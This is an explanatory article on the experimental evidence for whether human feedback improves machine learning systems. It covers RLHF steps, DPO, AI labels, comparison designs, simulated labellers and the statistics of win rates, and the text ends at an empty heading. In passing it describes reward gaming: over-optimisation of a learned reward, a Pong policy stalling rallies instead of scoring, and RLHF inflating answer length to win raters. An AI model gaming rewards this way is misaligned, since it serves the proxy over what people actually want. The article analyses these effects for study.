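# Does human feedback improve machine learning systems? The experimental evidence

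## How human input enters the training of a learning system

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs resemble a set of examples or earn a high score. People can contribute by writing sample answers, picking the better of two outputs, giving marks, taking over the controls when a robot goes wrong, or smiling or frowning while a sensor records them. Any such input that changes training is a human signal. An automated signal, such as a game score, a program's check that an answer is right, or another model's evaluation, needs no person at the moment it is produced. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained with both, and the practical question is whether human signals make the system better than automated signals alone would have.

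### Policy, reward, trial and error

For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about a first date the next day. He met the woman at a festival, they will cycle half an hour to the beach, the weather rules out swimming, and he is nervous. The model must summarise this in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

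A policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action. Here the policy is a language model, the situation is the post plus the summary so far, and the action is the next token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, so the same post can yield many different summaries. A reward is a number that rates how good an output is. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the policy produces an output, the output receives a reward, and an algorithm shifts the probabilities so that high-reward outputs become more likely.

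Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a thermostat. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many attempts it settles on heating when the room is below 70°F, because that earns more reward. A designer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for summaries. In the Reddit experiment, one model's summary mentioned the girl the man had met a few days before, while another left her out and mentioned the cycling and the nerves. The man's own summary mentioned a three-year relationship and used the word "terrified". Which is best depends on what a reader needs. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the wording that a summary shares with a human-written reference, so an invented fact can lower the score no more than a harmless synonym does.

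Reinforcement learning for language models also differs from the standard picture. The policy already has considerable ability when training begins, whereas the thermostat started with none. Each attempt consists of a post and its finished summary. The policy receives one reward for the whole text and has no next move to plan for.

### Where people come in

The summariser learns from human writing before anyone gives it feedback. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to predict the next token in example answers. Stiennon and colleagues took their examples from Reddit, where users often end a long post with a short "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) for other readers. They kept 123,169 of about 3 million posts. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers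 for a training set of about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A known weakness of SFT is that its training objective does not separate serious errors from trivial ones, and rewards copying the bad examples along with the good.

Preference pairs became the usual form of feedback in large part because judging is easier than writing. A person sees two summaries of the date post and marks the better one. The label is relative, so it carries information even if both summaries are poor or both contain a mistake. Lambert describes interfaces that collect more detail, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but training commonly reduces the answer to a choice of A or B.

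A scalar rating scores a single output, for example with a mark from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down under a chatbot's reply. The rater does not need a second output for comparison, but two raters may score the same output differently. Researchers sometimes convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

A person can also correct the policy while it acts. They could stop the summariser at its first wrong word and supply the right one, though a more natural example is steering a household robot's arm away from the wrong shelf. Corrections cover situations that expert demonstrations leave out. A policy trained only on expert behaviour has no examples of how to recover from a slip, so one slip leads to unfamiliar situations and then to more slips. Lambert recounts the analysis behind DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts, an expert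 marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and training continues on those labels. If the learner errs at a rate ε per step, its total error over L steps can grow as εL² under plain imitation but only as εL under DAgger. With one error per hundred steps and a task of a hundred steps, that means a hundred errors under plain imitation and one under DAgger, up to a constant factor. Lambert treats the bound as an analogy for language models, since its assumptions do not carry over exactly.

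People can also write down what they want once and have a model apply it. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an output, often made for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts. It has five hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts and taking each from a different culture and period, and five looser principles, such as clarity. An LLM judge, which is a language model used in place of a human assessor, scores the answer against the rubric. For the date post, a rubric might require the output to include the beach and the question of what to bring, and to add nothing that the man did not write. A constitution is a similar document whose principles are meant for many prompts. How much of the signal comes from humans depends on who wrote the criteria, and models now write many rubrics.

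All of these are deliberate. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) draw on an older distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or a remark not aimed at the system. A reader who winces at a summary, for example, gives feedback without meaning to. Somebody must then decide how to convert the wince into a numerical reward for training, because a camera or an electrode provides only a measurement.

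Metz and colleagues, following earlier work by Jeon and colleagues, treat each of these very different inputs as a choice from a set of options. For example, a person comparing two summaries chooses one of the two, and a person writing a summary chooses from everything they could have written. An algorithm can then infer a reward under which those choices make sense.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

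Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually brings human input into training through preference pairs. It starts from the summariser produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and has three steps, which a team can repeat.

**Collecting pairs.** For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources: the current policy, the supervised fine-tuned model, the users' own TL;DRs and some baselines. Hired labellers chose the better summary in each pair. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Including the policy's own summaries matters because labels help most when they cover the kind of text the policy produces.

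**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model takes a post and a summary and returns one number. The team built theirs from the SFT model by adding a small output layer that yields a score. To fit it they needed a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))
```

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two summaries. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so labellers should choose A about 73 times in 100. As Lambert points out, only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 0.73. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of 0.

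Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises the loss -log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the labeller in the example chose A, the loss is -log 0.73, or 0.31, and the adjustment to the scores is small. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment is nearly three times as large, in the opposite direction. This assumes that each summary has one underlying strength and that labellers who disagree are giving noisy readings of it. If half the labellers like brevity and half like detail, the fitted score falls somewhere between the two preferences.

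**Optimising the policy.** Labellers take no part in this stage. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on people's rankings for 33,000 prompts, then ran the last stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scores automatically, but its scores still count as a human signal because people's choices determined what it rewards.

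A learned score is only a stand-in for quality, and a policy can push it up after true quality has stopped rising (over-optimisation). The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

```
maximise   E[ r(x, y) ] - β · KL( π || π_ref )
```

In this formula, x is the post, y is the summary, E is the average over posts and summaries, π is the policy in training, and π_ref is the SFT model from which it started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from the SFT model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The penalty subtracted from a single summary's score is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). If the policy is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write a summary, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 2.0 becomes 1.7.

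Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those used to train the reward model.

### DPO, RLAIF and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same penalised objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert works through the algebra behind it. For the best possible policy, a summary's reward equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the post, and subtracting r_B from r_A cancels that term. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training widens the gap between the chosen summary and the rejected one.

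Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the RLHF procedure but has a language model choose the better summary. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which people wrote the principles and a model used them to compare pairs of answers. AI labels cost far less than human labels, and how well they replace human labels varies with the task.

A verifiable reward comes from an exact check, such as whether a final answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. A program computes the reward, so no one has to fit a reward model. For the date post, a program could confirm that the summary has fewer than 48 tokens, but not that it is good.

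### Why the human share is hard to isolate

Few developers of large models now use only one of these signals. Lambert's textbook, also called the RLHF Book, treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Three well-documented recipes illustrate the change: those for InstructGPT, the open model Tülu 3, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning.

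| Recipe | Example answers | Preference data | Exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 prompts, answers by labellers | 33,000 prompts, rankings by labellers | none |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million, mostly model-written | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | over 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier version, later a set of about 800,000 | reward models in the final stage | main reinforcement learning stage |

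The columns do not separate human input from machine input either. In mathematics, a right answer and a wrong one form a preference pair without anyone having to judge them. In Lambert's other example, a developer creates a pair by prompting a model twice for a poem about goldfish, once with the condition that every sentence start with the letter g and once without it. People still write prompts and difficult problems for stages that then run without further human input.

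Some training recipes from 2026 add another stage. Developers train a group of specialist models, called teachers, in areas such as code or mathematics. They then train one final model to match the teachers' next-token probabilities on text that the final model generates. Lambert counts nine teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A labeller's choice may therefore affect the final model only through a single teacher.

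The laboratories usually do not publish the proportions either. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models "is unknown", and as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the work of its crowd workers but gives no quantities. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly grading of developers out of 100, fell from 58 to 40, with training data among the most opaque areas. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since the 2025 edition added indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. An outsider cannot determine what the labellers contributed by examining a finished chatbot, because someone would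 have to train the system again without their data to find out.

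## Choosing what to compare the human-trained system with

A team that retrains a chatbot without its labellers' data can stop training earlier, or it can replace the data with more example answers, a formula or an AI model's labels. Each choice creates a different comparison arm, a version of the system trained like the human-trained one except for the thing under test. Whether human feedback "helps" depends on which arm the human-trained system is compared with.

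### The possible arms

For the Reddit summariser, a team could choose among these:

- No further training. The rival is the model as it stood before the human labels. If the human-trained version wins, the additional training did something, though other additional training might have done as much.
- The same amount of SFT. The rival gets further practice on example summaries. This tests whether people's judgements add anything to practice.
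- An automated reward. The rival trains on a formula such as ROUGE, which needs no labellers.
- AI labels. A language model chooses between the same pairs of summaries. Only the source of the choice changes, so this arm isolates the human contribution best.
- The true task score. Summaries have none, but a video game does. Training on it shows roughly how well a policy can do when it has direct access to the goal.

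The first arm is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a small Llama model on preference ratings from a diverse group of people. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the raters compared four anonymous models. After seeing one answer from each, they picked the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time and the original Llama 22.0%. The original already had Meta's own preference training, so the gap measures only what the new ratings added. The new model also wrote longer first answers (about 355 characters against 306), and each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being picked by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. The study was about personalisation and had no arm with AI labels on the same conversations, so it cannot show whether human raters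 were necessary.

### What to hold equal

The team must also decide how much of each input to supply. In the invented example below, people earn $25 an hour and can compare 50 pairs of summaries or write 10 in that time. An AI label costs one cent. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. The win rate is measured against the starting model.

| Training data | Cost of data | Human hours | GPU-hours | Win rate |
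|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 human comparisons | $1,000 | 40 | 10 | 64% |
| 400 human comparisons | $200 | 8 | 2 | 56% |
| 400 human-written summaries | $1,000 | 40 | 2 | 59% |
| 2,000 AI comparisons | $20 | 0 | 10 | 60% |
| 100,000 AI comparisons | $1,000 | 0 | 500 | 68% |

With 2,000 comparisons each, human labels beat AI labels by 64% to 60%. With $1,000 spent on each, AI labels win by 68% to 64%. Limiting training to 10 GPU-hours puts human labels ahead again, because that is too little compute to train on the 100,000 AI-labeled pairs. When people produce both kinds of data, the most important thing to hold equal is the hours they spend. Training on written examples beats training on comparisons when there are 400 of each, but does worse when people spend 40 hours on each.

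The right rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company with a fixed budget should match spending, as researchers have done with human and synthetic data. A hospital with three available specialists should match hours. Someone who wants to know whether people's choices contain information that AI labels lack should match the number of labels and use the same pairs.

Real experiments have the same problem. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compares several methods for training simulated robots, giving each the same number of labels. Some methods used ratings of single clips and others used comparisons between two clips, so a person would have to watch twice as many clips to provide the comparisons. The number of labels can also affect which method does better. In a summarisation experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling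 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), DPO did better than reinforcement learning when labelled pairs were few, and worse when they were plentiful.

### A model design from 2017

One of the best designs to copy is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged "Ant" run, and on seven Atari games. Every task has a built-in score, which the team could hide during training and use afterwards to measure how well the policy had learned.

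They ran three arms:

1. Human comparisons. Contractors read a short description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better clip. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained on its scores. The contractors answered 700 queries per robot task and 5,500 per game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.
2. Synthetic comparisons. A program answered the same kind of query by picking the clip with the higher true score.
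3. The true score. The policy trained on it directly, by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The synthetic arm makes the other two easier to interpret. Its difference from the score-trained arm shows the effect of replacing a score with comparisons, and its difference from the human-trained arm shows the effect of having a person make those comparisons.

The team also tried to keep the true score from leaking into the first two arms. A robot episode normally ends when the robot falls over, which is a clue that falling is bad, so they removed such endings. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

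On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained with the true score. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high score later. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

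The exception was Ant, where human comparisons clearly beat synthetic ones. The instructions told contractors to look first for a robot standing upright and only then for speed, and staying upright turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The true score also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Part of the credit arguably belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. A program that followed the same upright-first rule might have done as well, but the experiment did not include one.

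The Atari results were more mixed. Training on synthetic comparisons matched or came close to training on the true score on BeamRider and Pong, but did not catch up on Breakout or SpaceInvaders. Human comparisons usually did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. The team suggested that labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace at which labels arrived might explain the difference. On Qbert, the human-trained policy did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, the human-trained policy beat the one trained on the true score. An untrained policy making random moves rarely scores on Enduro because it rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

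Every human-feedback result in these comparisons comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. One of the researchers also supplied the labels for two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

A further experiment, using synthetic labels, showed that the systems being compared should match in when they receive labels, as well as in how many they receive. When the team collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and the rallies went on endlessly.

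The team then taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. No score for backflips existed, so the team could not run the synthetic and true-score arms. Human input is most useful for tasks without a score, which are also the tasks where its benefit is hardest to measure.

These effect sizes come from small policies that learned from scratch, so we can infer little from them about a language model that can already write a decent summary.

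### When a program plays the human

The 2017 experiments used a synthetic labeller alongside real contractors. Many later papers on "human feedback" use only a synthetic labeller. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than their authors.

The summarisation experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, for example, used the Reddit task of Stiennon and colleagues but replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters. The gold model chose the better summary in each training pair and judged the finished systems. Against the reference summaries, standard RLHF won 62.9% of the time and the new method 73.6%. This setup is useful for studying over-optimisation, because researchers can query the gold model as often as they like. But the result shows that the method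 recovers the preferences of the gold model, which may miss things that people notice. The team repeated the test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge and again found an improvement, from 57.0% to 70.4%. The result is therefore less dependent on one model, but neither test involved human judges or labellers.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study how to get the most from scarce expert time. A version of Claude Opus stands in for the expert, critiquing and scoring short stories by one smaller model and research plans by another. The comparisons are well chosen. Training directly on the expert's scores sets the ceiling, and training on a weak model's scores sets the baseline, which recovered 8% of the available gain for stories and 39% for research plans. Their best methods recovered all of it with a third as many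 expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for plans. Another method, using only about 3,000 judgements, recovered up to 35% for stories. At 15 minutes per story, a human editor would need about 750 hours to read and critique that many. A human editor might tire or change taste over that time, but Opus does not, so the experiment cannot show how such changes would affect the method's results.

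In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback on answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, producing careful reviews, casual comments in the style of a real user, and numerical scores. The new method and its main rival both learned from this same source, which is a good control. Using the casual comments lowered average accuracy in mathematics from 35.3% to 32.8%. That drop measures the effect of GPT-5-nano's imitation of ordinary users, so it is not an estimate of what a team would lose by relying on real ones. The initial training data also depended on an answer key, because the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for GPT-5-nano to review.

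Kirk and colleagues tested how much the substitution matters by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's profile. The simulated participants' overall preferences correlated with the real ones at 0.98 to 0.99, though across only four models. The match was poor for individuals. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the conversations that person had actually had, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations, against 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The version that read real conversations also reversed the top two models, which were close together. A simulation may therefore be good enough to detect a large difference between models but still rank them wrongly when the difference is small.

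GPT-4o's judgments were also biased by the order in which the models were listed. In the version with its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model top 45% of the time and the last-listed 7%. People only slightly favored the last position. *TellOnce (2026)*, a study of coding assistants, found a similar limit with a different kind of feedback. Its simulated user recovered the exact preference behind real corrections by five AI researchers about 67% of the time.

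Adding random errors to a simulated labeller does not fully solve this. *Efficient Exploration at Scale (2026)* uses a reward model trained on real human feedback and draws each simulated choice at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The simulated errors therefore have exactly the form that a standard reward model assumes, but a person's errors may not. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies b, the number that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A higher b means that a person picks the better option more reliably. If A is better by 1 point, a person with b at 1 wrongly picks B about 27 times in 100, and a person with b at 5 does so less than once in 100. A program that assumes b is 5 will therefore treat one mistaken choice of B as strong evidence that B is better. Ghosal and colleagues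 found that overestimating b does much more damage than underestimating it. A developer who tests only with an error-free labeller could easily overestimate b without noticing.

The gap between training on human and simulated ratings is sometimes small. Kharyal and colleagues recruited eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots, and trained on 100 ratings per person for each robot. The raters chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. Still, on Reacher, where an arm must touch a red target, policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. The raters had a clear goal and written guidance on good and bad behaviour, so their ratings could be expected to track the true score, but a short story has no such score.

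The gap between scripted and human labels varies even among robot tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

### Other explanations for a gain

Suppose the human arm uses real people and still wins. The labels may not be the reason.

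A human-trained system may also do better because it received extra data. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) gave every method the same number of labels, but their own method also received 50,000 steps of random robot behaviour, marked as worthless. It learned significantly better in 23 of 36 tests. They added the extra data deliberately, but other experiments can include it without saying so. The ratings in Kirk and colleagues' experiment were for answers from 21 language models, so the trained model may have learned from those answers as well as from the ratings. Training another copy on the same pairs with the labels shuffled would help to separate the two effects.

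A labeller may also be more capable than the model in training, so the model could improve by copying the labeller's knowledge. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback (2026)* includes a check on this, comparing its trained model with GPT-5-nano, the judge that supplied its feedback. The trained model did better on every task, which copying alone would not readily explain. The same question arises when one arm uses human specialists and the other a cheap model, because the arms then differ in expertise as well as in whether the feedback is human.

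Human and AI labellers should also get matching instructions and prompts. The upright-first rule in Ant shows how much a line of guidance can contribute, so an AI labeller should get the same line. Both should also get the same information about each clip. In a human test for *Residual Reward Models (2025)*, five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. The volunteers could ignore the reward, but their choices were no longer independent of the automated signal.

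Finally, researchers tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than its rivals. Ackermann and colleagues guarded against this by trying several strengths of the KL penalty for standard RLHF while leaving their own at its default. They also tested the parts of their method separately, including a change that made the penalty measure drift from the most recent policy instead of the original SFT model. In a single run, that change alone raised standard RLHF's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from a change that standard RLHF could also use.

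## Measuring the size and certainty of a gain

Suppose two summarisers differ only in that one was trained with human labels. Raters read a summary from each and prefer the one from the label-trained system in 310 of 500 comparisons, or 62%. The size of this gain depends on the measure, and its uncertainty is usually greater than the simplest calculation suggests. If the raters were mostly picking the longer summary, the gain may not reflect quality at all.

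### What the common measures leave out

A win rate counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. A system that is marginally better on 62 prompts and disastrously worse on 38 still scores 62%. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, with answers from three general chatbots. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, so about 40% were ties. OpenEvidence's win rate is 45% if ties count as zero, 65% if a tie counts as half a win, and 75% if ties are left out.

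Researchers often convert win rates into Elo points, a scale from chess that places many systems on one ladder. For a win rate w:

```
Elo difference = 400 × log10( w / (1 - w) )
```

A win rate w corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 log₁₀(w / (1 - w)), so a 62% win rate is a difference of about 85 points. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in other units, and a gap of 1 between two reward scores equals about 174 Elo points. Converting a win rate to Elo adds no information, and one number per system cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

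Researchers usually measure robots and software agents by task success, which counts a near miss as a complete failure and gives a clumsy success full credit. Comparing success rates also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, and over 20 trials such a gap may be noise. Graded scores for partial progress need fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which establishing a gap took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score.

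Learning speed is the number of labels, training steps or hours that a policy needs to reach a chosen score. Christiano and colleagues measured it in labels to compare human labellers with synthetic ones. A method can learn quickly and then level off below a slower one, so which method looks better can depend on the chosen score. Plotting the whole learning curve avoids this problem.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs on which the reward model agrees with the labeller. It can be measured without training a policy, but it predicts the policy's quality poorly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately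 accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. Accuracy is evidence that the labels contain a learnable pattern, but it doesn't establish that the pattern improves the policy.

A benchmark score, such as the percentage of mathematics problems solved, doesn't require human raters, but it covers only what the test's designers could check. Small tests are also unreliable at detecting small gains. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that one popular language test with 1,725 items could reliably detect only improvements of at least 1.62 percentage points. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63 percentage points on that test.

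### A 62% win rate, worked through

If all 500 comparisons are independent, the standard formula gives the uncertainty:

```
standard error = sqrt( 0.62 × 0.38 / 500 ) = 0.022
95% interval   = 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.022 = 0.58 to 0.66
```

Now suppose that 25 raters made 20 comparisons each. One rater likes brevity and another likes detail, so two verdicts from the same person resemble each other more than two verdicts from different people. An intra-rater correlation of 0.1 expresses a mild resemblance of this kind. The effective sample is then:

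```
500 / ( 1 + (20 - 1) × 0.1 ) = 500 / 2.9 = about 172
```

With an effective sample of 172 instead of 500, the interval widens to 55–69%. Recruiting more raters is a better use of money than asking the same people for more comparisons, which barely helps. If each rater made 100 comparisons, the total would be 2,500 but the effective sample would be only about 229, and it could never exceed 250 no matter how many more they made.

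Clustered standard errors make this adjustment from the data, without requiring a guess at the correlation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied them to benchmarks with related questions. On one set of mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On a reading test with many questions per passage, it tripled. Miller also recommends comparing two systems question by question instead of comparing their averages. The same questions tend to be hard for both systems, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question removes that shared variation. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

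Raters also make mistakes. Let p be the true win rate and q the probability that a rater identifies the better summary:

```
observed win rate = q × p + (1 - q) × (1 - p)
```

If the new system's output is better in 70% of comparisons (p = 0.70) and raters pick the better output 75% of the time (q = 0.75), the observed win rate is (0.70 × 0.75) + (0.30 × 0.25) = 0.60. A true gain of 147 Elo points is therefore measured as a gain of about 70. Collecting more comparisons narrows the confidence interval around 60% but does not move it towards 70%.

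Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to undo the shrinkage. In this simple case, the corrected win rate is (observed + q - 1) / (2q - 1). If the raters behind the 62% had an accuracy of 0.75, the corrected rate would be 74%. The correction stretches the interval too:

| Assumption | Win rate | 95% interval | Elo gain (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
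| 500 independent comparisons | 62% | 58–66% | 85 (54–117) |
| 25 raters with 20 comparisons each, correlation 0.1 | 62% | 55–69% | 85 (33–141) |
| The same, corrected for raters who are 75% accurate | 74% | 60–88% | 182 (67–354) |

The last row treats q as known exactly. In practice, a team estimates q by checking some verdicts against trusted labels, and the estimate adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the interval to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 such checks.

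The formula also assumes that raters err equally in both directions. Such errors shrink a real gain, but a bias shared by raters can produce an apparent gain where none exists. Suppose raters pick the human-trained summary 90% of the time when it is better, but pick the rival only 70% of the time when that is better, perhaps because the human-trained summaries are longer. If each system produces the better summary half the time, the human-trained system's observed win rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%.

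These intervals all describe two particular trained models and don't account for random variation between training runs. A second run on the same labels might do better or worse, so a claim about human feedback as a method requires several runs per arm.

### Evaluations that are too small

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If the true win rate were 55%, 500 independent comparisons would detect the difference from 50% about 61% of the time, and an effective sample of 172 would detect it about 26% of the time.

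Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons between a new system and the best competing system, taken from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. Typically, three workers rated each of 100 items. The team used several large datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary, then simulated thousands of experiments. With typical variation, this design had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly a full point on a five-point scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 required ten or more ratings per item. The simulation describes common practice better than it describes any single paper, because a third of the original experiments did not report the number of ratings per item.

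Small studies also exaggerate the gains they do find. With an effective sample of 172, an observed win rate has to reach about 57.5% to be statistically significant. If the true rate is 55%, any study of that size that finds a significant gain will therefore overstate the rate by at least about 2.5 percentage points. If papers with null results go unpublished, the literature will overstate the benefit of human feedback.

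### Length

Raters often prefer longer answers, and RLHF often produces them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, one of which, WebGPT, contains human comparisons of long answers to questions. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When the team compared rewards among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, and 27% and 53% remained on the other two datasets.

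Another arm of the experiment used no human labels. A formula replaced the reward model and scored each answer only by how close its length was to a target. On WebGPT, ordinary RLHF beat the SFT model 58% of the time, and the length-only version beat it 56% of the time. On RLCD, a dataset of machine-made preferences, ordinary RLHF won 63% of the time and the length-only version 64%. With 500 test prompts per dataset, a gap of one or two points between the methods could easily be chance.

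The judges were language models imitating human raters, so they may have had a length bias themselves. That bias cannot fully explain the length-trained model's results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer on average than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length under a KL penalty also made the answers more descriptive. A win over the SFT model is therefore weak evidence that a reward model learned anything specific from people. Adding an arm trained only for length is an easy way to test whether it did.

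Where nobody has run that arm, length control offers a statistical adjustment. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to a judge's verdicts:

```
P(system wins) = logistic( system + length difference + prompt difficulty )
```

Setting the length term to zero then estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. When one GPT-4 model was told to be detailed instead of concise, its raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the adjustment also raised the correlation with rankings from human votes on the public site Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. However, some long answers are better because they contain more, and the adjustment removes part of that advantage too. Reporting both win rates lets readers see how much a result depends on length.

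Length bias in LLM judges may be fading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found correlations between length and verdict below 0.011, though they used only one grading prompt. The bias persists among human judges. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, every system had a positive margin on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two.

### Confident style

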